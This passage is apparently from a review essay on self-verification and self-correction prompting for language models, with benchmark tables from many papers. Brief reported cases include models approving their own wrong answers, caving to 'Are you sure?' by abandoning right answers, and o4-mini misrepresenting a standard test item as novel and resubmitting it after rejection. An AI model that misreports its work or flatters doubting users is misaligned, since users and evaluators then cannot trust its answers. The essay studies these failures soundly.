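But a new prompt changes the whole distribution, and none of the assumptions guarantees that the remaining answers keep their old proportions. Suppose a model answers 5 cents with probability 0.5, 10 cents with probability 0.3 and 50 cents with probability 0.2. If a check rules out 50 cents and the other two scale up evenly, 5 cents rises to 0.625. But if the check also leads the model toward the subtraction, 5 cents could fall to 0.4 and 10 cents rise to 0.6. The right answer, 5 cents, would then be less likely than before, even though the set of possible answers is smaller and still includes it.

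The first part can also fail, because it requires every condition the check adds to be true of the problem. A model that misreads the question while checking may write down a false condition, and S_VF can then exclude the right answer.

The second assumption is also poorly supported. Wu and Yao argue for it on the grounds that most people believe P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems are much harder to solve than to check) and that language models are aligned with the majority. But people's beliefs about complexity theory are not evidence of how well a model checks answers. One of their experiments is better evidence. Accuracy rose significantly when the candidate answer was correct and the prompt did not reveal this. However, accuracy would rise in the same way if the model tended to agree with whatever answer it was shown.

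I would not put much weight on the theorem, then, but it does describe one way the prompt could work.

### How much it gained

Wu and Yao compared the prompt with ordinary chain of thought on models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61.6% → 74.5% | 47.4% → 56.2% | – |
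| Qwen2.5-3B | 79.0% → 87.2% | 59.8% → 65.6% | 30.8% → 32.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 90.9% → 95.8% | 75.6% → 78.8% | 42.4% → 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | – | – | 49.5% → 50.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 49.6% → 60.1% | 23.0% → 31.0% | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.1% → 80.2% | 42.2% → 48.6% | 31.4% → 32.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.2% → 88.6% | 45.6% → 52.6% | 27.1% → 30.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | – | – | 43.4% → 48.0% |

Accuracy rose in every case. The gains in mathematics were substantial, especially for the smallest models, but most of the gains on GPQA-Diamond were too small to mean much individually, since one percentage point there is two questions. Wu and Yao explain that science questions depend more on knowledge, which a check can't provide.

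But the prompts also differed. The multiple-choice prompt doesn't open the answer with "If the answer 1 is correct,", so the model is freer to skip or rush the check. Without a version with only the opening or only the check, it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Replacing 1 with 2025 in the mathematics prompt made little difference, so the number doesn't seem to matter.

Asking the model to check an answer makes its reply longer. Averaged over the models, output rose from 366 to 534 tokens on GSM8K (46%), from 808 to 1,110 on MATH500 (37%) and from 739 to 902 on GPQA-Diamond (22%). Wu and Yao call this "almost free". The check adds fewer tokens than sampling several full solutions would, but they did not compare it with a plain prompt that asks for a solution of the same length.

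The prompt was also tried on reasoning models. With it, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 94.9% on GPQA-Diamond and made about 30% fewer errors, which amounts to roughly four more correct answers.

### Passing on only the last answer

An arbitrary candidate makes little sense for a task like writing a program. For such tasks, Wu and Yao have the model produce a first answer in the ordinary way and then use that as the candidate. Repeating this gives an iterative version, Iter-VF:

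1. Start with a candidate A₀, which is either a trivial answer or one from ordinary chain of thought.
2. In round i, give the model the question and Aᵢ₋₁, have it verify Aᵢ₋₁ and then solve the problem from the beginning. Its answer is Aᵢ.
3. After B rounds, return the last answer. (The rounds can also stop once two successive answers agree, but Wu and Yao turned this rule off in their comparisons.)

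Each round's prompt includes the previous answer but not the reasoning behind it. This keeps the prompt short and means that a faulty argument can't carry over to the next round, although a wrong answer can.

On MATH500, Iter-VF did better than four other methods when the budget was small. One was ordinary self-correction, which gives the model all its earlier reasoning and asks it to reflect and refine. The accuracy of self-correction collapsed as the history grew, in line with what Huang and colleagues had found. Self-consistency, which samples several independent solutions and takes the most common answer, improved steadily but modestly. Iter-VF stayed ahead of it, though the budget is measured in calls, and a verifying call uses more tokens than a plain one. Wu and Yao expect Iter-VF to level off earlier than some other methods if the budget is very large.

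The coding results include a tougher baseline, in which the model makes two independent attempts and gets credit if either is right. On HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, Llama-3.1-8B solved 81.1% of the problems in one attempt and 84.8% under this two-attempt rule. Self-correction's second answer was right 85.9% of the time. Iter-VF reached 90.2%, beating the two-attempt baseline even though only its final answer counted. On MBPP, another set of programming problems, Iter-VF scored 61.5%, slightly below the two-attempt baseline's 62.6% but well above self-correction's 56.2%.

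### Problems it made worse

With Verification-First, models got some problems wrong that they solved with plain chain of thought. Wu and Yao don't give a count, but they describe such cases as non-negligible, especially for models of around 3 to 8 billion parameters.

Sometimes the model rejected the candidate without noticing which condition it broke, then continued as if it had not checked. In other cases it checked the candidate correctly but then made a mistake in solving the problem. One problem said that repairs had increased a house's value by 150%. The model correctly rejected 1 as the profit, but then took the new value to be 150% of the purchase price and missed the right answer, $70,000. In a problem about omelets, it counted the three eggs per omelet twice and got 21 dozen instead of 7 dozen. Wu and Yao suggest that the extra instruction uses up capacity that a small model needs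 for the problem itself. They conclude that the method improves accuracy on average but can hurt on a given problem.

### Approving plausible work

Asking a model to check its own answer has a further difficulty, because the model usually judges that answer to be right. Using "1" as the candidate answer avoids this. Lu and colleagues found that models that were better at solving problems were more likely to approve a wrong answer when they or a closely related model had written it. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more of each other's mistakes they approved.

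This could simply mean that strong models make convincing mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with medical questions about images. It used only wrong answers, hid which model had written each one, and adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how often verifiers approved each model's errors. All six verifiers still approved their own errors more often than those of other models.

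The evidence is less clear on harder mathematics. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of its own correct solutions but only 85.1% of GPT-5's, and it was worst at rejecting its own wrong solutions. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's wrong solutions, so some of the errors in them were probably just hard to spot.

### Finding an error and fixing it

A model that flags an answer as possibly wrong may still be unable to locate the error. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested this in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, using 2,186 pieces of reasoning that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five simple tasks. In one piece, PaLM 2 was sorting four words alphabetically and left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where such errors were.

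The models did much worse. GPT-4, the best of five, gave the right location (or correctly reported no error) in 52.87% of cases. PaLM 2, which was checking its own work, reached 24.65% at best. Judging each step separately helped the models find errors but also led them to report more errors in sound reasoning. Tyen and colleagues suspect that each additional judgment is another chance for a false alarm.

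They then gave PaLM 2 the true location of the first error. The software kept everything before that step, had the model write the step again until it came out differently, and let it continue from there. As a control, they did the same from a randomly chosen step:

| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers lost, true location |
|---|---|---|---|
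| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Knowing where the error was clearly helped, and Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding errors is the main obstacle to self-correction. I think this is right, but "fixing" an error here only means trying again from the last good step. Samanta and colleagues also object that continuing from a correct beginning takes no more ability than solving the problem in the first place. Even with the location given, most wrong answers stayed wrong.

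These models are now old, but locating errors was still a problem in 2025. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to find the first mistake in a student's solution even when given a reference solution. Samanta and colleagues prompted models to write one observation, calculation or deduction at a time, so that each step had a clear boundary. The models then found their own first errors more reliably than in ordinary chain of thought, and larger models benefited more. But the best results, a 20–40% improvement, came when an answer key had already shown that the answer was wrong.

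### Prompts that make the check more specific

Some recent prompts specify what the check must contain, to prevent careless approval. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) has the model check the candidate answer for particular faults, such as arithmetic errors or violated conditions. The paper's reason is that a verifier that merely writes another fluent solution can end up rejecting a correct answer. For the same reason, the prompt in *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (2026) tells the model to keep its answer unless it finds a clear inconsistency.

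A longer checking prompt comes from *ODAR* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a system that routes questions by estimated difficulty. On the middle route, GPT-5.1 answers and Claude 4.5 Sonnet checks. The prompt tells the checker to restate the proposed answer and its main reasoning, check each logical step, judge the answer "CORRECT" or "INCORRECT", and supply a corrected solution if it is wrong. Restating the reasoning is meant to stop the checker from accepting an answer just because it looks right.

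Removing this protocol lowered accuracy from 98.2% to 96.9% on the MATH competition problems and from 95.4% to 94.2% on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. When Ma and colleagues sent every question through the middle route, average accuracy was 79.2%, compared with 77.6% for a single model. That is a small gain from a second call to a different and more expensive model, which should be better able to catch mistakes than the model that made them. The numbers also warrant some caution because the paper gives the system's accuracy on MATH as 98.2% in its main results but 96.7% in a comparison of ways to choose between answers, and it dates its version of GPT-5.1 to January 2025, before OpenAI had released GPT-5.

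Even with the four steps, the checker sometimes approved answers superficially. Two annotators reviewed a random sample of 100 of the system's wrong answers and found 12 in which the checker had approved a mistake. In some, it repeated the first model's misconception. The 12% is a share of all the system's errors, including those on questions the checker never received, and it received only about 35% of questions. The rate at which it approved wrong answers could therefore be much higher than 12%, and Ma and colleagues do not report it.

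## The refinement step: asking the model to criticise and rewrite

In a refinement step, the model criticises its answer and then writes a new one that takes the criticism into account. Three methods from 2023, Self-Refine, RCI and Reflexion, made this loop popular, and each paper reported large gains. Later that year, Huang and colleagues showed that several of those gains came from the way the tests were run.

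### Three loops from 2023

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used a single model M with three prompts: one to write an output, one to criticize it and one to rewrite it. If x is the task, yₜ the draft in round t and fbₜ the feedback on it, the loop is:

1. y₀ = M(p_gen, x)
2. fbₜ = M(p_fb, x, yₜ)
3. yₜ₊₁ = M(p_refine, x, y₀, fb₀, …, yₜ, fbₜ)

In one example, the task is to write code that adds up the numbers from 1 to n. The first draft adds them one at a time. The feedback calls this slow and suggests the formula n(n + 1)/2, and the second draft uses it. The feedback prompt contains worked examples of criticism that points to a particular phrase or line and proposes a concrete change. The rewriting prompt includes every earlier draft and criticism, so that the model can avoid repeating its mistakes. The loop ends when the feedback contains a stop signal, or after four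 rounds.

Madaan and colleagues tried this on seven tasks and reported an average gain of about 20 points. Four of the tasks show how uneven the gains were:

| Task | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies, preferred by a judge | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Sentences that must use 20–30 given concepts | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
| Making code faster | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
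| Grade-school mathematics | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

The dialogue scores come from a judge who chose between the original reply and the revised one, so each pair adds up to 100, and both scores would be 50 if revision made no difference. GPT-4's revised replies won about three in four comparisons. That is a good result, but the "gain" of 49 points is the difference between the revised and original replies' scores, which isn't comparable to a 49-point gain in accuracy.

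In mathematics, revision barely raised scores. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When the model received outside feedback that its answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than five points.

Recursive criticism and improvement (RCI), a method by Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023), uses two instructions, which Huang and colleagues reproduce. The first is "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." The second tells the model to improve the answer based on those problems. Both instructions are the same for every question, and the model sees the whole conversation so far. The reported gains were about 7% on the GSM8K word problems and 15% on CommonsenseQA.

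*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduces a loop for agents, models that act over many steps. An "actor" attempts the task and an "evaluator" scores the attempt. If the attempt fails, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and the actor starts again with that reflection in its prompt. The prompt usually holds only the last one to three reflections. The loop ends when the evaluator passes an attempt.

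The evaluator differed from task to task. For AlfWorld, a set of household chores in a text-based environment, one version was a simple rule that triggered reflection if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. With this rule the agent completed 130 of 134 chores over a series of trials. For HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the software compared each answer with the correct one. For programming, the model wrote its own tests and ran them. Shinn and colleagues reported gains of 22 points on AlfWorld, 20 on HotpotQA and 11 on programming.

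They also tested whether the reflection itself mattered. On HotpotQA, giving the model its previous attempt with a reflection raised accuracy eight points more than giving it the attempt alone. So a written criticism can help once the model has been reliably told that it failed. People still build agents this way. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes one that writes a reflection after a zero score and keeps at most three reflections.

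### Without the answer key

The published tests of RCI and Reflexion on reasoning questions used the known correct answers (oracle labels) to end the loop as soon as the model answered correctly. The model could therefore correct a wrong answer but had no chance to change a right answer to a wrong one.

Huang and colleagues ran the same kind of loop with and without the labels, for up to two rounds. Without them, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer:

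| Model and question set | First answer | With oracle labels | One round, no labels | Two rounds, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
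| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

Every score rose with the labels, but without them none rose and most fell. Some of the differences are small, and GPT-4 answered only 200 questions in each of the first two sets and 100 in the third, but GPT-3.5's large drop on CommonsenseQA was measured on 1,221 questions.

Almost all of the gain to 89.7% in that row could have come from learning that the first answer was wrong. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, and GPT-3.5's first choice was wrong 24.2% of the time. Suppose a program took over on those questions, crossing out each rejected option and picking at random from the rest. With two tries at the four remaining options, it would find the right one half the time, raising accuracy to 75.8 + 12.1 = 87.9%.

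The transcripts show how a review can turn a right answer into a wrong one. GPT-3.5 was asked what a fencing thrust with a sharp sword toward a person would result in, and it correctly chose "puncture wound". When told to find problems with its answer, it wrote that fencing swords are usually blunted and switched to "competition". The wrong options in CommonsenseQA tend to be loosely related to the question, so a model that has to find a problem can usually make a case for one of them.

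In one math problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four cost $5.00. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that 30 days would cost $75. On review, it again got $2.50 a day, but multiplied by 15 instead of 30 and apologized for a mistake it had not made. In another problem, about gift bags, the review helped. GPT-3.5 had allowed for absent guests twice, and the second pass removed the error. But in mathematics GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones.

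Perhaps "find problems" was simply a bad instruction. Huang and colleagues therefore tried three other wordings on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-70B, again with 200 questions per set. The table gives accuracy after one round and after two:

| Feedback instruction | GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | GPT-4-Turbo, CommonsenseQA | Llama-2, GSM8K | Llama-2, CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answer) | 91.5% | 84.0% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
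| Assume the answer could be right or wrong, and report serious problems | 88.0%, 90.0% | 81.5%, 83.0% | 43.5%, 36.5% | 37.5%, 36.5% |
| Determine whether it's correct; if wrong, find the problems | 90.0%, 90.0% | 74.5%, 81.0% | 46.5%, 30.5% | 26.0%, 37.0% |
| Verify whether it's correct, and explain | 91.0%, 91.0% | 81.5%, 83.5% | 58.0%, 41.5% | 24.0%, 43.0% |

None of the three instructions improved scores, but the wording made a difference. After two rounds with the last instruction, GPT-4-Turbo got only one fewer question right on each set than it had at the start, which is too small a drop to count as harm. Llama-2 did badly with all three.

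### More calls and better instructions

Oracle labels were the first of three faults that Huang and colleagues found in earlier studies. Another was comparing methods that use several model calls with only a single answer. Such a method should beat other ways of using the same number of calls.

Their example is multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. They tested it with three copies of GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and compared it with self-consistency, which takes the most common of several independent answers. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

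| Responses per problem | Debate | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate improved on a single answer, but voting did better with the same number of responses. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate is a kind of vote, in which the models settle on an answer by reading one another's responses instead of by counting. The criticism seems to add nothing beyond that. Self-correction by one model does even worse against voting. One round, which takes three calls, left GPT-3.5 at 75.1% on these problems, while a vote among three answers from a slightly different version reached 82.5%.

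The remaining fault was a weak first prompt. In Self-Refine's constrained-generation task, CommonGen-Hard, the model has to write a text that includes 20 to 30 given concepts. The prompt for the first draft contained only examples, each with a list of concepts and a sentence, and no instruction to include every concept. The feedback prompt revealed this requirement through a question about which concepts were missing, so the second pass had a better description of the task than the first.

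Huang and colleagues added one sentence to the first prompt, telling the model to write a paragraph that included all of the concepts. They measured the share of concepts covered:

| First prompt | One call | After Self-Refine (seven calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, as Madaan and colleagues reported it | 44.0% | 67.0% |
| Original, rerun by Huang and colleagues | 53.0% | 61.1% |
| With the requirement stated | 81.8% | 75.1% |

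One call with the better instruction outperformed the seven-call loop, and adding the loop to that instruction made the result worse. This is only one of Self-Refine's seven tasks, so it doesn't refute the results on the others. But the same question applies wherever the feedback prompt names a goal, such as efficient code or a positive tone, that the first prompt could have named too. Huang and colleagues also limit their conclusion to reasoning, and allow that revision may help with style or safety, where a model is better at judging its own output.

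### Neutral wording and zero temperature

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, replied that Huang and colleagues had tested self-correction under bad conditions, with biased instructions and a temperature above zero.

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the software picks the next token. At zero, it always takes the most probable one. Suppose that a model reviewing its answer gives the verdict "right" a probability of α at a temperature of 1. At temperature T, the probability becomes

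α^(1/T) / (α^(1/T) + (1 − α)^(1/T))

If α is 0.7, the model gives the opposite verdict 30% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 16% of the time at 0.5 and never at 0. Lowering the temperature removes random changes of mind. (It also makes the model repeat the same mistake every time if the more probable verdict is the wrong one.)

Temperature can explain only part of the earlier results. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at temperature zero, and both models still lost accuracy. Liu and colleagues' measurements also suggest a modest effect. They kept GPT-3.5's first answers on CommonsenseQA fixed and varied only the temperature of the review. Accuracy rose by 0.08 points at temperature zero and fell by 2.4 points at 1. GPT-4-Turbo's results hardly changed until the temperature reached 1.5.

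The wording mattered more. Liu and colleagues compared three sets of instructions at zero temperature. The first was the RCI pair, "find problems" and "improve your answer". The second asked if the question and answer were correct and, if not, where the logic went wrong. The third asked the model to verify whether the response "provides the most appropriate answer to the question" and then to answer the original question again. It avoided even the words "correct" and "incorrect", which they suspected of influencing the model. These are the results over all six sets of questions:

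| Model | First answer | "Find problems" | "Is it correct?" | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8% | 69.1% | 73.5% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.1% | 80.5% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 55.2% | 56.0% | 55.8% | 56.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8% | 62.1% | 71.8% | 74.8% |

With neutral wording, all four models gained between 0.6 and 1.1 points. This is good evidence that suspicious wording caused much of the damage, but weaker evidence that the models can correct themselves. On CommonsenseQA, the neutral prompt mostly worked by getting GPT-3.5 to leave its answers alone. The model spoiled 11 right answers and repaired 12 wrong ones, a net gain of one question out of 1,221, whereas "find problems" led it to spoil 149 and repair 32.

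One of their side experiments helps explain where a gain can come from. GPT-3.5 answered CommonsenseQA with no written reasoning and got 75.35% right. When it had to give reasons before its verdict in the review, accuracy rose to 75.92%, the same score it got with ordinary chain of thought and no review. When the verdict came before the reasons, accuracy fell to 74.77%. Here the second pass was an indirect way of getting the model to write out its reasoning before answering.

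The largest gains in the paper are somewhat suspect. Qwen2.5-14B rose from 74.5% to 88.6% on GSM8K with the neutral prompt. But its starting score was below that of the three-billion-parameter version (85.2%), and Wu and Yao measured 90.9% for Qwen2.5-14B on the same test with plain chain of thought. Most likely, something was wrong with the first answers, perhaps their format, and the second pass repaired it, which would make this another case of a weak first prompt. Liu and colleagues also compare three calls with one, so their results don't show that a neutral review is a better use of two extra calls than a vote.

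### Answers that keep changing

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction*, studied why models abandon correct answers. Their main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions. After the model's first answer, the user replied, "Are you sure? Think and answer again."

| Model | First answer | Second answer | Right answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
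| GPT-3.5-turbo | 74.6% | 62.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 79.2% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 49.2% | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.2% | 69.0% | 28.5% |
| o1-preview (reasoning model) | 83.6% | 78.7% | 13.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 79.7% | 78.1% | 7.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B's second answers were about as good as a coin toss. DeepSeek-R1 lost the least, but o1-preview lost as much as GPT-4o.

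When the researchers repeated the request for ten rounds, GPT-3.5-turbo changed its answer more than six times on 81.3% of the questions. They call this answer wavering. A model that keeps switching between yes and no is evidently not moving toward a better answer, and its final accuracy depends on when the conversation stops.

Because the Llama models' internal states are accessible, Zhang and colleagues could also check whether the model's favored answer changed within a single reply. A transformer processes each token through a stack of layers. With a technique called the tuned lens, they estimated at each layer which answer the model would give if it stopped there. The favored answer changed more often during the second pass (14.1%) than during the first (8.3%). In Llama-3-8B, the question "Are you sure?" and the denial "You are wrong." had very similar effects on these estimates. This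 suggests that a prompt writer can't assume an instruction is neutral to the model because it sounds neutral to a person.

The other part of their explanation is prompt bias. They removed pieces of the conversation one at a time and measured how much the log-probability of the final answer changed. When the model abandoned a right answer, the instruction to reconsider most often had the greatest influence. When it kept the right answer, the original question tended to matter more. In those cases the model's first answer was never the most influential piece, even though the final answer matched it. The model seems to have answered the question again instead of relying on its first answer.

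This suggested a simple remedy, which was to repeat the question after "Are you sure? Think and answer again." Doing so cut GPT-4o's loss from 4.9 points to 0.5, and the share of right answers that it overturned fell from 11.3% to 6.0%. GPT-3.5-turbo still lost 7.2 points and Llama-3.1-8B lost 17.2. As with neutral wording, repeating the question mainly limited the harm. Fine-tuning the models on ten or fewer examples of keeping a right answer turned the losses into small gains, but that changes the model as well as the prompt.

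Zhang and colleagues also returned to the three tasks that Shinn and colleagues had used, and removed statements such as the one telling the agent that it had failed. Without that information, GPT-4o's success rate on the AlfWorld chores fell from 35.1% to 14.2% on the second pass. On HotpotQA it fell from 67% to 65%, and on the HumanEval programming tasks from 79.4% to 72.6%. In one chore, the agent first succeeded in putting two pillows on a sofa by carrying them one at a time. On the second pass it tried to save effort by picking up both at once, which the environment doesn't allow, and failed.

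These results all predate mid-February 2025. When Zhang and colleagues later tried a few questions by hand on a newer GPT-4o, they saw fewer failures, and the model stuck more firmly to its answers, right or wrong. Reasoning models still show something related to wavering. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that these models form an early guess at the answer, often without writing it down, and tend to reflect far more than necessary when their later reasoning conflicts with it.

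### Second attempts at an open-ended task

Most of the questions so far have one right answer, but Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, chose a task with many. They had models come up with new questions for the cognitive reflection test, which includes the bat-and-ball puzzle. A valid question had to have a single right answer and a tempting wrong one, be clear and not too complicated, and not copy an existing test item. In half of the sessions the models invented the questions, and in the other half they had to find existing trick questions that were not already part of such a test.

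Five of the eight models were reasoning models (o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 with extended thinking and a DeepSeek model), and the other three were GPT-4.1, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama 4 Maverick. Each session began with four questions. Three language models judged them, and a question failed if any judge found a fault. The model then explained what had gone wrong with each failed question, wrote advice for itself and tried again. Some retries came with an explanation, some with keywords or step-by-step instructions, and some with no advice.

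| | Valid at first | Valid after reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing questions | 17.2% | 28.1% |
| Finding questions | 28.9% | 60.2% |
| All sessions | 23.0% | 44.1% |

The score nearly doubled, yet most of the retries failed. Of the 567 second attempts that were still invalid, 484 (85.4%) had the same kind of fault as the first attempt. Weatherhead and colleagues describe this as a share of all reflection attempts, but it covers only the failed ones. The 197 failed questions were each retried in four ways, making about 788 attempts, so roughly 61% of all attempts repeated the fault.

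Both things can be true because of how the score works. The model retried only the questions that had failed and kept the ones that had passed. The score could therefore go up but never down, just as with oracle labels. If p is the share that is valid at first and r the share of retries that succeed, the final score is

p + (1 − p)r

With p = 0.230 and a final score of 0.441, r is about 0.27. So the total can rise by 21 points even when nearly three-quarters of the retries fail.

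The formula also gives a rough estimate of what luck alone would do. If every retry were a fresh draw with the same 23% chance of success, the final score would be 0.230 + 0.770 × 0.230 = 0.407, so luck could account for most of the rise to 0.441. For the invented questions, fresh draws would have given 31.4%, more than the 28.1% that the models reached after reflecting. For the found questions, they would have given only 49.4%, against an actual 60.2%, so reflecting or being told that the first answer was wrong may have helped there. This calculation is crude because it ignores differences between models and sessions. But it fits the paper's finding that retrying without any advice did about as well as retrying with keywords or instructions, and that only explanations did somewhat better.

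The 85.4% repetition rate is also less striking than it looks, because a few kinds of fault were so common that a second failure would often match the first by coincidence. When Weatherhead and colleagues shuffled the faults at random, 74.7% still matched, about 11 points below the models' actual rate. The judging is somewhat uncertain too, since the judges agreed only moderately with people.

Reasoning models had no advantage in either set of results the paper reports. In the main analysis, their average gain was 0.036, compared with 0.111 for the other models. These averages are inconsistent with the paper's results for individual models, in which both groups gained about 0.22.

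In one session, o4-mini had to find a trick question that was not in the cognitive reflection test. It chose the riddle about doubling lily pads, which is one of the test's standard items, and wrote in its reasoning that the riddle was widely shared but not part of such tests. After the judges rejected the riddle, o4-mini justified and submitted it again.

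## The revisiting cue: "Wait" and the failure to correct one's own errors

A revisiting cue is a word such as "Wait" that the software adds to the end of what the model has written before having it continue from there. This makes the cue a form of prefill. Most of the second passes described so far began instead with a new message from the user, such as "Are you sure? Think and answer again."

A chat model reads the whole conversation as one text, with markers that show whose turn each part belongs to. When the user asks for a review, the model's earlier reply is finished, and the model starts a new one addressed to somebody who seems to doubt the first. When "Wait" is instead added to the model's own reply, nobody has asked for a review or expressed doubt. The model simply continues the text, and in ordinary writing "Wait" is often followed by a second thought. The cue also makes the model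 less likely to stop, because "The answer is 3. Wait" is not a natural place to end a reply.

### From reasoning models to non-reasoning models

The forced "Wait" became known through a model that had been trained to reason. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions, each paired with reasoning from a Gemini model. Whenever the resulting model, s1-32B, was about to end its reasoning, the software suppressed the end marker and appended "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry". After the cue, it reread the question, went through the letters again and found three.

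On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the forced "Wait" raised accuracy from 50% to 57%, or two more problems. The gains leveled off after about six uses, and forcing the model to continue too often could send it into repetitive loops. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that appending "Wait" could raise accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged. Most answers barely changed, and on some problems the models switched back and forth between answers.

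s1-32B had been trained on examples of how to reconsider an answer. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) asked whether "Wait" also works on models without such training, and why those models need it.

### The same error in two places

A model that leaves an error uncorrected may not know the right answer, or it may know it and not use it. To distinguish these cases, Tsui put the same error in two places. In the internal condition, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the model continues a reply of its own that already contains "The answer is 3." In the external condition, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model begins a new reply. In Tsui's example, the model ended its turn without comment in the internal condition but explained that the answer is 2 in the external one.

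The "blind spot" compares how often the model reaches the right answer in the two conditions:

blind spot = 1 − P(right | error in the model's reply) / P(right | error in the user's message)

Tsui sets the blind spot to zero if the denominator is zero. A value of 1 means the model never recovers from the error in its own reply, and 0 means the error's position makes no difference. On one of the three datasets, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 1.9% when the error was in its own reply, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.019/0.652 = 0.971.

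The blind spot can be large even when a model fails to correct most errors in either position. On the hardest dataset, the same model scored 18.1% and 2.0%, which gives a blind spot of 0.89.

The datasets differ in difficulty and in where the errors came from:

- SCLI5, short for "Self-Correct Like I am 5", has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as C for the letter that comes after A.
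- GSM8K-SC has 1,313 grade-school word problems. GPT-4.1 introduced one mistake into each solution, which then led to a wrong answer.
- PRM800K-SC has 448 mathematics problems with faulty solutions that language models had really produced.

Tsui tested 14 open models: four Llama models, seven Qwen models (four of them Qwen3 models in non-thinking mode), DeepSeek-V3, Phi-4 and Mistral Small. Each ran at temperature zero and could write up to 1,024 tokens. The blind spot averaged 64.5% but varied widely between models. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own reply, while Qwen3-14B recovered from 0.4%, or one question out of 286.

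The gap also appeared in two closed models that allow prefill, Claude 3.5 Haiku (52.5%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (41.4%). On logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects, two of the tasks Tyen and colleagues had used, the gap averaged 62.8% across the models tested.

### Adding one word

Tsui then appended a single word after the error in the model's reply. The table gives the average share of right final answers for the 14 models:

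| | SCLI5 | GSM8K-SC | PRM800K-SC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the model's reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| The same, followed by "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| The same, followed by "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| The same, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Error in the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

"Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. This average probably somewhat understates the gap that remained on the harder sets, because models did better on SCLI5 with "Wait" than with the error in the user's message, which makes the blind spot there negative. Still, "Wait" more than quadrupled accuracy on GSM8K-SC without adding any information about the problem.

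For six of the models, Tsui also tested a reasoning counterpart. These scores are averages over the three datasets:

| Non-reasoning model | Alone | With "Wait" | Reasoning counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.567 | 0.902 | 0.908 (DeepSeek-R1) |
| Phi-4 | 0.325 | 0.701 | 0.707 (Phi-4-reasoning-plus) |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.117 | 0.868 | 0.843 (thinking mode) |
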